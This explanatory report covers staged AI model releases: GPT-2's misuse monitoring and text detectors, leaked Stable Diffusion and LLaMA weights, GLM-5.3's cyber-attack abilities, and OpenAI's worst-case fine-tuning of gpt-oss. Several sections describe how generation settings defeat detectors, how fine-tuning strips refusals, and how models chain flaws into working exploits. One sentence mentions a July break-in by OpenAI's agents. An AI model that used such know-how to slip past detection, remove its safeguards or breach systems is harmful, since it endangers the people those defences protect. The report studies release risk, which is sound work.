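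In August OpenAI wrote that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could change its plan to publish the full model. It did not say how much misuse would be enough. In May it had listed its considerations, including how easily people could get coherent text from each model size, how soon others might build something similar, what experts inferred about unobserved uses, and the demand for beneficial uses. The lack of much observed misuse was therefore one of several reasons for the final decision.

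### What the larger versions added

In the first of two sets of surveys, Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain showed people stories that GPT-2 had written from the opening paragraphs of a real New York Times article. Each of the three largest versions of GPT-2 produced 20 stories, and the researchers kept the three or four most readable. Readers judged the 355-million version's stories credible about 66 per cent of the time, and those from the two largest versions around 75 per cent of the time, which was statistically similar to the result for real articles. OpenAI's August post reports results from one group of readers of 72 per cent for GPT-2 and 83 per cent for the newspaper.

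In their first study, Kreps and McCain selected the best outputs, as a propagandist with time to choose would. They skipped this step in their second study because a large spam or disinformation campaign would probably skip it too. They took 300 stories from each version, used a program to delete stray advertisements and similar debris, and recruited 200 people per version to read one story each. The readers rated the story's believability, accuracy and clarity, and the researchers combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 10. The average was 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model.

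Both steps roughly doubled the model's size, but the first added 0.65 points and the second only 0.19. Chance could explain the second gain in a sample this small, though Kreps and McCain presumed it would become statistically significant with more readers. Of the full model's 200 readers, 19 gave full marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the next-largest version.

OpenAI cited the small increase as a reason to publish. This argument about marginal risk is sound for the case Kreps and McCain tested, because the full model's short English news stories were only slightly more credible than those from the 774-million version, which was already public. But every story in the second study began with the same sentence about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. The surveys provide little evidence about other subjects or languages, or about a fraudster who exchanges several messages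 with a victim.

The comparison also used OpenAI's own previous release as its baseline. Measured from the 355-million version instead, the increase was 0.84 points.

The readers' comments suggest why model size mattered less than one might expect. Many noticed errors but explained them away because the story as a whole sounded plausible. Others suspected "fake news", but nobody said a machine might have written the story. The larger versions mainly made the stories more accurate, but readers cared more about whether they were believable.

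Middlebury researchers Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie tested what fine-tuning could add by training separate versions of GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing they had assembled (white supremacist, jihadist, anarchist and Marxist-Leninist). They generated about 50 texts from each version, compared the most distinctive words, and used software to group the texts by topic. The groups matched the ideologies fairly cleanly, and the researchers concluded that fine-tuned versions "can produce substantively consistent text". There were lapses, such as a text from the white supremacist version that attacked Christianity for several lines, apparently because a manifesto in the training material had set out such arguments to refute them.

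Newhouse and colleagues measured vocabulary and topics but did not test whether the texts would persuade or recruit anyone, though they planned a survey of experts and ordinary readers. Still, they showed that a small outside team could adapt GPT-2 to a purpose that OpenAI feared. Comparing the four published sizes unmodified would not have revealed this. The Middlebury researchers also confirmed that training on narrow material tended to make GPT-2's text seem more human to readers, so someone who wanted to misuse GPT-2 and had a small model and a good set of examples might have had less need for the large one.

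### How well detectors worked

If platforms could reliably recognise GPT-2's text, they could remove it, and publishing the model would be less dangerous. OpenAI built several detectors and tested them on equal numbers of human and machine texts, so random guessing would be right half the time.

The simplest detection method compared how often particular words and pairs of words appeared. It was 88 per cent accurate on unrestricted outputs of the smallest version, but only 74 per cent accurate on those of the full model. Another method used GPT-2 itself to calculate how probable a text was, and reached 83 to 85 per cent accuracy on a kind of output that is relatively easy to detect. When OpenAI fine-tuned the generator on Amazon reviews and kept the original model as the detector, accuracy dropped to 76 per cent. The best detector, a separate language model that OpenAI had fine-tuned for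 the task, was about 95 per cent accurate on text from the full model.

That figure depends on how the text is generated. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the user decides how to choose among them. One common setting picks only from the 40 most likely words, while another permits all of them. OpenAI trained a detector on text that the full model generated under the first setting. It was about 99 per cent accurate on more text of that kind, but about 50 per cent accurate, no better than chance, on text from the second setting. Training on text from a third setting worked much better, and the resulting detector scored between 94 and 97 per cent on every combination of model size and setting that OpenAI tested. However, OpenAI could test only the settings it knew about, and an evader may find another. Short texts were also harder to classify, and accuracy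 passed 90 per cent only at around 70 words, which is longer than many social media posts.

Even 95 per cent accuracy is too low for a platform where most text is human. Suppose that GPT-2 wrote 100 of 10,000 posts and that the detector misclassifies 5 per cent of each kind. It catches 95 of the GPT-2 posts and wrongly flags 495 human ones, so only about one flag in six is correct. In August OpenAI estimated that a working system would need an accuracy of 99.9 per cent or more. At that level, about ten in eleven flags in this example would be correct.

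Newhouse and colleagues found a way to use a much weaker detector. They tried GROVER, a model from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, on text from their fine-tuned versions. GROVER missed most of it but almost never flagged human writing. An analyst could therefore suspect a whole network of accounts if the detector flagged even one or two per cent of its posts. In a network with 1,000 posts, that would be 10 or 20 flags, when human writing would produce almost none. This method works against large campaigns but much less well against someone who writes a single fake email.

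Solaiman and colleagues drew no strong conclusion about detection. They expected larger models to be harder to detect and thought platforms would have to rely on other signals, such as how quickly an account posts and which accounts share an internet address. Because platforms already used these signals against human spammers, Solaiman and colleagues were somewhat reassured that cheaper text alone would not produce a wave of abuse. OpenAI published its detector for researchers but conceded that it would also help people trying to evade detection.

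### What people did on the forums

OpenAI's staff monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organised hate movements. They also consulted security experts and defence and intelligence policymakers. They divided possible misusers into three tiers. The lowest tier consisted of people with little skill or money, driven by ideology or curiosity. The middle tier consisted of people with moderate programming skills who might build a malicious product, such as a web spam tool. The highest tier consisted of skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, including those working for governments.

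The staff found people discussing misuse but found no direct misuse in any public forum. A few users announced plans, but none shared clearly malicious code, and those who talked about misusing GPT-2 showed little understanding of how to do it. Some people discussed spam and phishing, but the staff saw no code or documentation for either. Discussion had declined by the mid-May release.

This is better evidence than no discussion would have been, because the staff could see some of the people who wanted to misuse the model and could judge that they lacked the ability. That is a reason to expect little from them for some months. The decline in discussion is weaker evidence. It happened while only the smallest version was public, and Solaiman and colleagues attributed the earlier talk to press coverage of the February announcement. People may have lost interest because the model was no longer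 in the news and was too weak to be much use to them.

The result also cannot be converted into a rate. Solaiman and colleagues do not say how many forums or posts they examined, or estimate what share of planned misuse would have appeared there, so the rule of three cannot be applied.

The staff had more evidence about the middle tier. Programmers had already built software that connected GPT-2 to Reddit and the chat service Discord, both of which malicious groups used. Solaiman and colleagues considered the potential for malicious use high, but thought that such groups would be slow to fit these tools into a working operation and that the immediate risk was minimal. They based this forecast on how such groups usually work and gave no date for it.

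Solaiman and colleagues thought the highest tier was the most likely to have the resources and motivation to misuse GPT-2, but they could hardly observe it, because such groups do not plan their operations on public forums. OpenAI said that it could not devote significant resources to countering these groups and left that work to governments, specialised companies and its outside partners. It knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models, but not what came of the experiments. The clean record therefore mainly covered the people least capable of serious harm.

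Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged these limits, writing that their findings did not rule out misuse by state-level actors or visible misuse in the future. They also described how misuse could become easier for unskilled actors. In 2019 it was still difficult to get GPT-2 to write convincing messages consistently without a person checking them. This gave programmers an incentive to build a public service that would do it for others, much as an app had let people without technical skills make deepfake videos. Solaiman and colleagues called this a substantial threat whose timing was hard to predict. In terms of the formula for total misuse, they expected Nₜ to jump at some point but could not say in which period.

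### From small models to large ones, and from months to years

Publishing a small version first helps predict misuse of a larger one if misuse grows gradually with size. A little misuse of the 355-million-parameter version would then suggest that larger versions would be misused more, and no misuse would be mildly reassuring. But some kinds of misuse become practical only above a certain level of reliability. Suppose a spammer wants to send 10,000 messages. If half of a model's outputs are nonsense, someone has to read every message first, and the spammer might as well use templates. If 99 in 100 are usable, the spammer can send them all unread. A spammer might therefore ignore every version below that level of reliability and immediately adopt the first one that reaches it.

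OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as outputs became more reliable and coherent. If that is right, the lack of misuse of the smaller versions may show mainly that they were not yet good enough.

The detection experiments tested whether a detector trained on a small version would work on a larger one. One detector, which OpenAI had trained on unrestricted text from the smallest version, was 99 per cent accurate on that version's text and 85 per cent accurate on the full model's. Detectors trained on a larger version worked well on smaller ones. A platform that prepared its defences using only the first public version would therefore have been less ready for the last. OpenAI addressed this in May by publishing a large sample of outputs from all four versions, including the two it was still withholding. Researchers could then study the full model's text half a year before anyone could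 download the model. This advantage of staging doesn't depend on how early users behave.

Kreps and McCain's laboratory results came from the full model, but how the public would use that model had to be inferred from the smaller versions already released. The largest of these was the most relevant, but evidence about its use was the most limited because it had been public for the shortest time.

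Extending the conclusions over years is harder still. Solaiman and colleagues identified four trends to watch: models that run on ordinary devices, finer control over what a model writes, better analysis of risks, and easier tools. Three of the four would tend to increase the number of people who could misuse GPT-2. One developer had already put the 124-million version on the iPhone, and a website called Talk to Transformer let anyone use the published versions without programming. Solaiman and colleagues expected the skill and money required for misuse to keep falling, which implied that their finding about unskilled users would eventually stop being true.

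But better models would also appear, and they would reduce the marginal risk from GPT-2. By 2022 Meta had made a downloadable language model with 175 billion parameters, which Solaiman lists in her survey of releases. It was more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2. A propagandist with access to such a model would have little reason to use GPT-2, so the 2019 release could add little harm in later years even if text generators in general caused a great deal. OpenAI's decision may therefore have remained safe for longer than its monitoring could show.

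### Others could build it anyway

An obvious objection to the staged release was that others could reproduce GPT-2 whatever OpenAI did. OpenAI had acknowledged this in February, but argued that withholding the model would at first limit how many organisations could publish something similar, and would give the field time to discuss what to do.

By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, independently reproduced the model and announced that he would publish it, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, students at Brown University, published their own reproduction in August, partly to show that it could be done.

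OpenAI's decision thus kept a model like GPT-2 out of public hands for about six months. By the time OpenAI published its own full version in November, the public already had a comparable model, so withholding GPT-2 any longer would have prevented little misuse. This is a stronger argument for publishing in November than the quiet forums, because it does not require an estimate of how much misuse would occur.

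If the Middlebury team had discovered a serious danger in October, OpenAI could have kept its own weights private, but anyone could still have downloaded the students' model. Once a close substitute is public, further monitoring during a staged release may help others prepare defences, but the developer can do little to prevent misuse by withholding its own weights.

OpenAI also could not reliably find out how soon others would match GPT-2. Before the announcement, it did not know whether or when other laboratories would publish comparable systems. Laboratories tend to keep unpublished research private, and Solaiman and colleagues reported that they were largely unable to learn the status of replication efforts. They therefore recommended better communication between organisations. Leahy's change of mind suggests that such conversations can delay a release, but Gokaslan and Cohen's decision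 shows that one group can end the delay for everyone.

The objection is stronger when a model is cheap to copy. Students could reproduce GPT-2 within months because training a model of its size was relatively cheap and OpenAI had described its method. If only a few companies can afford to train a model, a public equivalent might take longer to appear, and withholding the model would then achieve more.

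### Keeping the weights secret until the last stage

Anyone who wants evidence about the full model before publishing it has to let outsiders use it, and each person who receives a copy of the weights could pass it on. Solaiman and colleagues recognised this trade-off between the number of partners and the chance of a hack or a leak. If each of n recipients has the same small chance q of leaking the weights, and they act independently, the chance of at least one leak is

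1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 1 in 1,000, the chance of a leak is 0.4 per cent with four recipients and 63 per cent with 1,000. A developer that adds recipients to observe a more representative group is therefore more likely to lose control of the model before learning anything from them. OpenAI kept the group small for GPT-2, so it learned little about ordinary users.

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion differently in August 2022. According to its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, more than 10,000 testers were making 1.7 million images a day with the model. At that rate, ten days of testing would produce a far larger record of use than OpenAI ever had for GPT-2. In the same first stage, the company offered the weights to researchers who applied for access and promised a public release "soon".

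The weights then leaked, 12 days into the hosted release. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* gives 17 August as the date of the incident, in which users of the anonymous forum 4chan reportedly obtained the model early and made pornographic images of celebrities with it. Stability AI's chief executive, Emad Mostaque, called the leak "unfortunate", according to a TechCrunch article that Mind Matters (2022) quotes. The official release followed on 22 August, according to Willison's (2022) *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*. If these dates are right, the leak shortened the trial by less than a week, and most of what followed would have happened anyway. But the company could no longer postpone the release, just when signs of misuse might have given it a reason to.

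Meta lost control of its language model LLaMA in a similar way, though it had not announced a public release. On 24 February 2023 it offered the weights to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that someone posted them on 4chan a week later. Users put copies on other sites, Meta sent takedown requests, and one programmer soon had a mid-sized version running on a laptop. A Meta spokesperson told CyberScoop that some people had tried to circumvent the approval process, but defended the strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness. US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote in a letter that June, published by Hawley's office, that the company's vetting and safeguards seemed to have been minimal.

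Solaiman considers restrictions on who may download a model a useful barrier but an unreliable one, because researchers share things with colleagues and the developer cannot see them do it. Hosted access avoids this problem, but testers who cannot fine-tune the model may miss the kind of result that the Middlebury team got by fine-tuning GPT-2.

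## The staged release of GLM-5.3 in 2026

The Beijing company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, staged the release of GLM-5.3 over two weeks, compared with the nine months OpenAI took for GPT-2, and let outsiders test the full model rather than a weaker one. It had released the predecessor, GLM-5.2, with open weights on 16 June 2026. On 14 August it announced GLM-5.3 and gave selected security partners access, and by 28 August anyone could download the weights. Z.ai built both models from the same base model, and government testers had examined GLM-5.2 in July. Their results can therefore be compared with the capabilities that further training produced from the same base a few weeks later.

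### GLM-5.2 and its first assessments

Nine days after the June release, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described GLM-5.2 as a rival to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at long tasks using tools, at roughly half the running cost. Government testers soon estimated its abilities more modestly.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 on 70 short cybersecurity tasks, ranging in difficulty from the level of a technically trained beginner to that of an expert with ten years' experience. It did about as well as the best models released four months earlier. AISI also had it attempt a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. It got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading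 Open Weight Models on Cyber?* therefore put open models 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

AISI thought it had slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune its set-up to get the most out of them. But nobody was defending the simulated network, so the result may overstate what the model could do against a well-guarded company. AISI also cautioned that it could not predict from its figures whether later open models would match the large jump made in April by two closed models, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

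The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, finished its own tests of GLM-5.2 on 8 July. One of them, ExploitBench, uses 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. A model has to turn each flaw into a working attack and earns points for each stage it reaches. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4 per cent of the points and Mythos Preview 57.2 per cent. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open model at its release. It rated the model level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February and well below the best closed American models.

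In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which overtook GLM-5.2 in tests that UK AISI and CAISI ran together. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11, while the best American models reached step 28 or 29.

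### Two weeks with chosen partners

Z.ai said it delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights because the model was good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters on 14 August that the company wanted to complete security assessments and strengthen the safeguards first. Access began with a small group of launch partners, and Z.ai promised to reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified delaying an open release on safety grounds before. Concordia AI co-wrote a risk framework with Z.ai, so Wagner was not an independent observer, but such a delay does seem to have been new.

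Z.ai has disclosed much less about the results. Its model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), the description published with the weights, contains benchmark scores and detailed test conditions. It does not report any findings from the two weeks, describe what the partners tried, or give any score above which Z.ai would have kept the weights private. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, concluded that outsiders cannot judge what the delay achieved. He says the weights were released on 28 August. The Italian technology company noze, in an article also titled *GLM-5.3*, gives the date as 25 August, in which case the delay would have lasted eleven days rather than two weeks.

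Z.ai can reserve functions for verified users only on a service it runs. The company acknowledged in its announcement that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It kept a little influence through the licence, which requires any company that sells access to hosted models and has more than $10 billion in annual revenue to pass a Z.ai security review before using GLM-5.3 commercially. This requirement covers a few very large cloud providers and doesn't affect criminals with private copies.

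### More training on the same base

Z.ai's documentation page *GLM-5.3* (2026) attributes every improvement over GLM-5.2 to post-training. The company's own scores show how large the improvements were.

| Test | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Trigger known bugs in open-source programs | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench | Turn browser flaws into attacks | 24.4% | 54.4% |
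| ExploitGym, two-hour budget | Complete up to 869 attack-building tasks | 29 | 105 |
| ExploitGym, six-hour budget | The same tasks with more time | 39 | 130 |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Carry out long jobs through a command line | 4.6 | 28.3 |

The gains were smallest on CyberGym, where GLM-5.2 already did well, and much larger on the tests that require a working attack. CyberGym's 1,507 tasks concern bugs that people had already found and disclosed, as noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) notes, though the benchmark is often described as a test of finding vulnerabilities. In June, GLM-5.2 was within seven points of Anthropic's Mythos 5 on CyberGym, where Mythos 5 scored 83.8 per cent. It was much further behind on ExploitBench, where Mythos 5 scored 78 per cent, and GLM-5.3 closed more than half of that gap. An analyst who looked only at CyberGym in June might have concluded that GLM-5.2 had little left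 to gain.

Z.ai had expected some of this, because it had added material and practice environments on software vulnerabilities to the training to make the model better at finding flaws. Although the company knew this base model best, it had not expected the ability to keep growing so quickly over a few more weeks of training, or the model to start planning complete attacks in several stages.

Z.ai produced these figures for its own product, and nobody had verified them when it announced them. In the ExploitGym comparison, Z.ai adjusted the time budgets for each model's speed, so "two hours" does not mean two hours on a clock. The notes in the model card list GLM-5.3 and two Chinese rivals as the models tested this way, but not GLM-5.2, so part of the jump from 29 tasks to 105 could come from a difference in test conditions. The ExploitBench gain is more reliable, because the government testers'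 scores for GLM-5.2, 21.4 and 24 per cent, are close to the 24.4 per cent that Z.ai reported. Z.ai evidently did not exaggerate the gain by understating the older model's score.

### How long the July results stayed valid

AISI and CAISI measured what GLM-5.2 could do in July, and nothing about GLM-5.3 suggests that they measured it badly. But their tests could not show how much ability further training would add. Within six weeks, GLM-5.3 scored more than double CAISI's 21.4 per cent using the same base model, so the earlier score was not a limit on what people could get from that model.

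However, Z.ai has far more resources than an ordinary user, and a fraudster who downloaded GLM-5.2 in June could not have done this training. CAISI put the company's market value at 65 billion dollars in July. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, and the uncompressed file is about 1,500 gigabytes, so even a single training run requires a large cluster of specialised chips. Z.ai also had to build the practice environments. Some contain tasks that would take an experienced engineer several days, and each needs an automatic check that the model cannot cheat. AI agents produced many of the environments, but Z.ai says building them still takes a lot of human labour.

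For an assessor in June, then, the answer depended on who held the weights. Someone who ran GLM-5.2 as published had a model that scored about 24 per cent on ExploitBench. A team with Z.ai's means could reach 54 per cent, and perhaps more, since Z.ai does not report that the gains had levelled off. Groups in between, such as professional criminals with some money and a few engineers, are the hardest to assess, because Z.ai spent far more than they could and its result doesn't show how far they could have got.

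Once Z.ai released GLM-5.3 at the end of August, even people with no ability to train a model could download the improved version. An attacker who wants the best free model will now choose GLM-5.3 or something newer, so the harm that GLM-5.2 adds has probably fallen. The July assessments may still be fairly accurate about the consequences of releasing GLM-5.2, but they were a poor guide to what attackers would be able to download by September.

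### Outside tests of GLM-5.3

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, 20 days after the later of the two release dates given for the weights. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released up to then and estimated that it was about four months behind the American frontier. The American models in the comparison included some available only to vetted users.

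Anthropic published its own tests at the end of September. On ExploitBench, it counted only complete attacks, and GLM-5.3 produced 50 in 410 attempts. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to trusted organisations, produced 56. Chance could easily explain this difference. On an internal Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 did so in none. This result is weak evidence of improvement on its own because, by the rule of three, a model with no successes in 100 tasks could still have a true success rate of up to 3 per cent.

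Anthropic's researchers also tried the model on unreported flaws. In one session, GLM-5.3 found several in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer. The model ran for about a day and needed less than an hour of a researcher's attention. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, combined two publicly known flaws into a working attack in eight hours, which cost $20.40 in computing and took 20 minutes of human attention. These were single demonstrations by professionals who knew what to ask for. They show that the model can save an expert a great deal of time, but Anthropic did not report how a beginner would fare. Outside testers also found the model's safeguards weak.

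Anthropic sells access to closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, and it would gain if governments or customers became wary of open ones. It used the results to argue that governments should test capable models independently. Z.ai had a commercial reason to present the same model as powerful, so the two companies' agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem. CAISI's result matters more because CAISI has no product to sell. Anthropic said its own findings broadly matched CAISI's.

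CAISI's July score for Mythos Preview on ExploitBench was 57.2 per cent, and Z.ai's score for GLM-5.3 was 54.4 per cent. The test set-ups differed, but Anthropic's count of complete attacks also put GLM-5.3 just behind Mythos Preview. The large gain that Z.ai reported on ExploitBench therefore appears to be real.

AISI had placed GLM-5.2 four months behind the closed models on its short tasks, and two months later CAISI placed GLM-5.3 about four months behind. The lag stayed about the same because the closed models had improved too. It is also an average over different skills. By Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 had fully caught up at triggering known bugs, but Mythos 5 still completed nearly twice as many tasks as GLM-5.3 on ExploitGym with the longer budget. AISI regards the lag as time for defenders to prepare, much like NTIA's "policymaking runway", and Z.ai's two extra weeks added little to those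 four months.

### The case for publishing

Z.ai argued that advanced security tools should not be limited to a few closed-model companies and the organisations they select. Volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source software, and they rarely have a security team or a contract with a leading laboratory. The company started a programme called Open Source Shield to audit selected projects and give their maintainers access to the model.

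There is evidence that GLM models help defenders. After the release of GLM-5.2, Z.ai and several Chinese security teams began using the company's models to look for vulnerabilities in widely used software. By August, after expert review, they had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, the oldest of them about 40 years old. Hugging Face also used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July. Tse and colleagues count this kind of use among the main benefits of open weights, because defenders can run the model on their own machines, adapt it and respond without depending on a provider. A company whose code must not leave its premises cannot use a hosted model for this work.

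However, finding a flaw protects users only once someone repairs it. On 18 August Z.ai's public register listed 53 of the 2,436 vulnerabilities as disclosed and 2,383 as still confidential. Developers may have quietly fixed some of the confidential ones. But by 28 August at the latest, anyone could download a model capable of finding similar flaws, and probably some of the same ones. The bottleneck is human effort, because maintainers have to sort through all the candidate flaws, even though an attacker needs only one that works. In an earlier trial that noze describes, CyberGym collected 759 crashes, of which 35 still occurred in the latest versions of the programs. Manual checking left 9 confirmed new vulnerabilities.

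Cornelißen doubts that publishing the weights helped attackers much. Even the most heavily compressed copy takes up 217 gigabytes, and anyone who can afford a machine for that could have bought access to a hosted model for 20 dollars. The cost argument is sensible, but Cornelißen also notes that no provider can block a self-hosted model. The hardware barrier may not last. According to noze, one program already runs GLM-5.2 on about 25 gigabytes of memory by reading the rest of the model from disk as needed. It runs more slowly this way, but that may not matter to an attacker who can leave a machine working for a week.

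### What the two weeks could establish

Two weeks can be enough to measure a model's ability. AISI and CAISI published preliminary results on Kimi K3 one week after its launch and four days before Moonshot's planned deadline for publishing the weights. They had to omit many of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, but they established that it was well below the leading closed models at building attacks. Z.ai's partners also had the model that the public would receive, whereas OpenAI's record of public use before the full release of GPT-2 came from three smaller versions.

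A fuller assessment takes longer. CAISI finished its report on GLM-5.2 22 days after the model's release, and its report on GLM-5.3 appeared 34 days after Z.ai's announcement. A window of about six weeks would have let Z.ai read CAISI's findings before it decided. It would also have given maintainers three times as long to work through the confidential vulnerabilities. This is perhaps the better argument for a longer delay, because those repairs protect people whatever the test results are.

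The two weeks could establish almost nothing about misuse. If 200 people at partner organisations used the model throughout, they would account for about 100 user-months. Even with perfect detection, finding no misuse would be compatible with misuse in up to 3 per cent of user-months. This limit would apply only to people Z.ai had picked because it trusted them.

Months of monitoring after the weights were released would cover a wider range of users, but by then Z.ai could no longer withdraw the model. Z.ai could have avoided that problem by first giving the general public hosted access for several months. However, this would have kept the model from defenders who cannot send their code to an outside service, while Moonshot was already offering a fairly strong open alternative.

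Z.ai produced the gain from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 on its own machines, so even monitoring every user of GLM-5.2 from June to August would not have revealed it in advance. To find out in June how much the base model could gain from more training, someone would have had to do that training.

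## Laboratory tests before release, and gains found afterwards

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, it fine-tuned private copies of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then measured their abilities. In this kind of worst-case fine-tuning test, the developer does what a capable misuser might do, and so estimates the most that users could achieve instead of forecasting what they will do. If even a well-funded expert can't get useful help with a biological weapon from the weights, it matters much less how many people download them.

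Developers of earlier open models mostly reported how often the model refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that refusal rates describe only the version the developer released. A model that refuses every question about dangerous pathogens scores zero on a test of the subject, even if it could answer correctly, and the score can jump once somebody removes the refusals.

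### The attacker in OpenAI's test

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI imagined an attacker with machine learning expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but could train the released model much further.

The researchers trained a version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, to comply with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and its general abilities held up. They also trained one version for biology and another for cybersecurity using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces what succeeds. OpenAI kept all these versions private. It also tracks whether models can speed up AI research, but did not try to maximise this third ability because gpt-oss was far from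 a worrying level and the researchers doubted that a little more training would change that.

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets the threshold for concern at "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. No written test measures that directly, so the researchers compared test scores with those of human experts, three open-weight rivals (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged below High.

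### Biology

The paper and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describe four main biology tests. The last column shows how the fine-tuned model compared with the experts.

| Test | Task | Expert benchmark | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | about 20% | above |
| Tacit Knowledge | Choose answers that depend on hands-on experience | 80% | below |
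| ProtocolQA | Explain what went wrong in a published laboratory procedure | 54% | below |
| TroubleshootingBench | Do the same for unpublished procedures | 36.4% | below |

The tests use different kinds of expert score as benchmarks. On Tacit Knowledge, the answers that most experts chose score 80 per cent. An expert who does better than four in five colleagues scores 63 per cent, and every model beat that. For TroubleshootingBench, a new test, scientists with doctorates wrote down 52 procedures from their own laboratory work, so a model could not have found the answers online. Twelve scientists took the test to set the benchmark.

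The released model scored about zero on the long written answers because it refused to give them, while the fine-tuned version scored higher than the experts. Part of the improvement across the biology tests came from removing refusals and part from greater ability, especially at using a web browser. The fine-tuned version still scored below the experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had identified this as the model's weakest point and trained it specifically for the task.

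The fine-tuned model scored one point above o3 on Tacit Knowledge and below it on the other three tests. The model card covers the final release rather than the near-final version in the paper, and it reports o3 ahead on Tacit Knowledge as well. Margins of error are several points wide on some tests, so a one-point difference means little.

The fine-tuned model matched Kimi K2 on Tacit Knowledge, scored slightly higher than DeepSeek R1 on ProtocolQA, and was indistinguishable from all three other open models on the long answers. It clearly outscored them on TroubleshootingBench, as did gpt-oss before fine-tuning. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

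### Cybersecurity

The cyber training had much less effect. The researchers used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a contestant breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to read a hidden text. They trained the model on 264 of these challenges and kept the professional-level ones for the final test. Its score on that test rose by less than the margin of error, to 3 percentage points below o3's. In five simulated networks, where an attacker has to carry out a whole operation, no model succeeded unaided.

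Wallace and colleagues explain why a little specialised training added so little to gpt-oss's performance on the cyber tasks. The original model never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The browser hardly helped either. The model didn't try to use it in 74 per cent of cases and found useful information in only 4 per cent. Most failures happened because the model managed its time badly, mishandled its tools or abandoned promising approaches too soon, problems that had little to do with security. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively for long tasks, so the small gain did not surprise the researchers.

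They also tried having the model imitate a stronger model's successful solutions, and using software that proposed several next steps and let the model choose the best. None of these methods added more than four points.

Simply trying again was more promising. The researchers fitted this curve to the chance of solving a professional challenge within k attempts:

P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α measures how much a retry adds. If α is 1, the attempts are independent, and a model that succeeds one time in five would need seven attempts for its chance of at least one success to pass 75 per cent. But a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same problems, which pushes α below 1. On the fitted curve, gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to solve 75 per cent of the professional challenges. Wallace and colleagues thought a well-funded group could manage this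 when searching open-source code on its own machines, but that needing so many attempts would probably deter someone trying to go unnoticed on a live system. The well-funded group's main obstacle is the cost of computing, which is likely to fall in the years after a release.

### How the results supported release

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity, even after this training. Wallace and colleagues also judged the marginal risk small, because on most of the biology tests some open model already scored at or near the level of released gpt-oss. Two of the three comparison models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, had come out while OpenAI was still testing, which strengthened that argument. They still acknowledged that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability.

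OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival models. Their worst-case scores would probably have been higher than the scores OpenAI measured, so the comparison probably overstated what gpt-oss added, which is an error on the side of caution.

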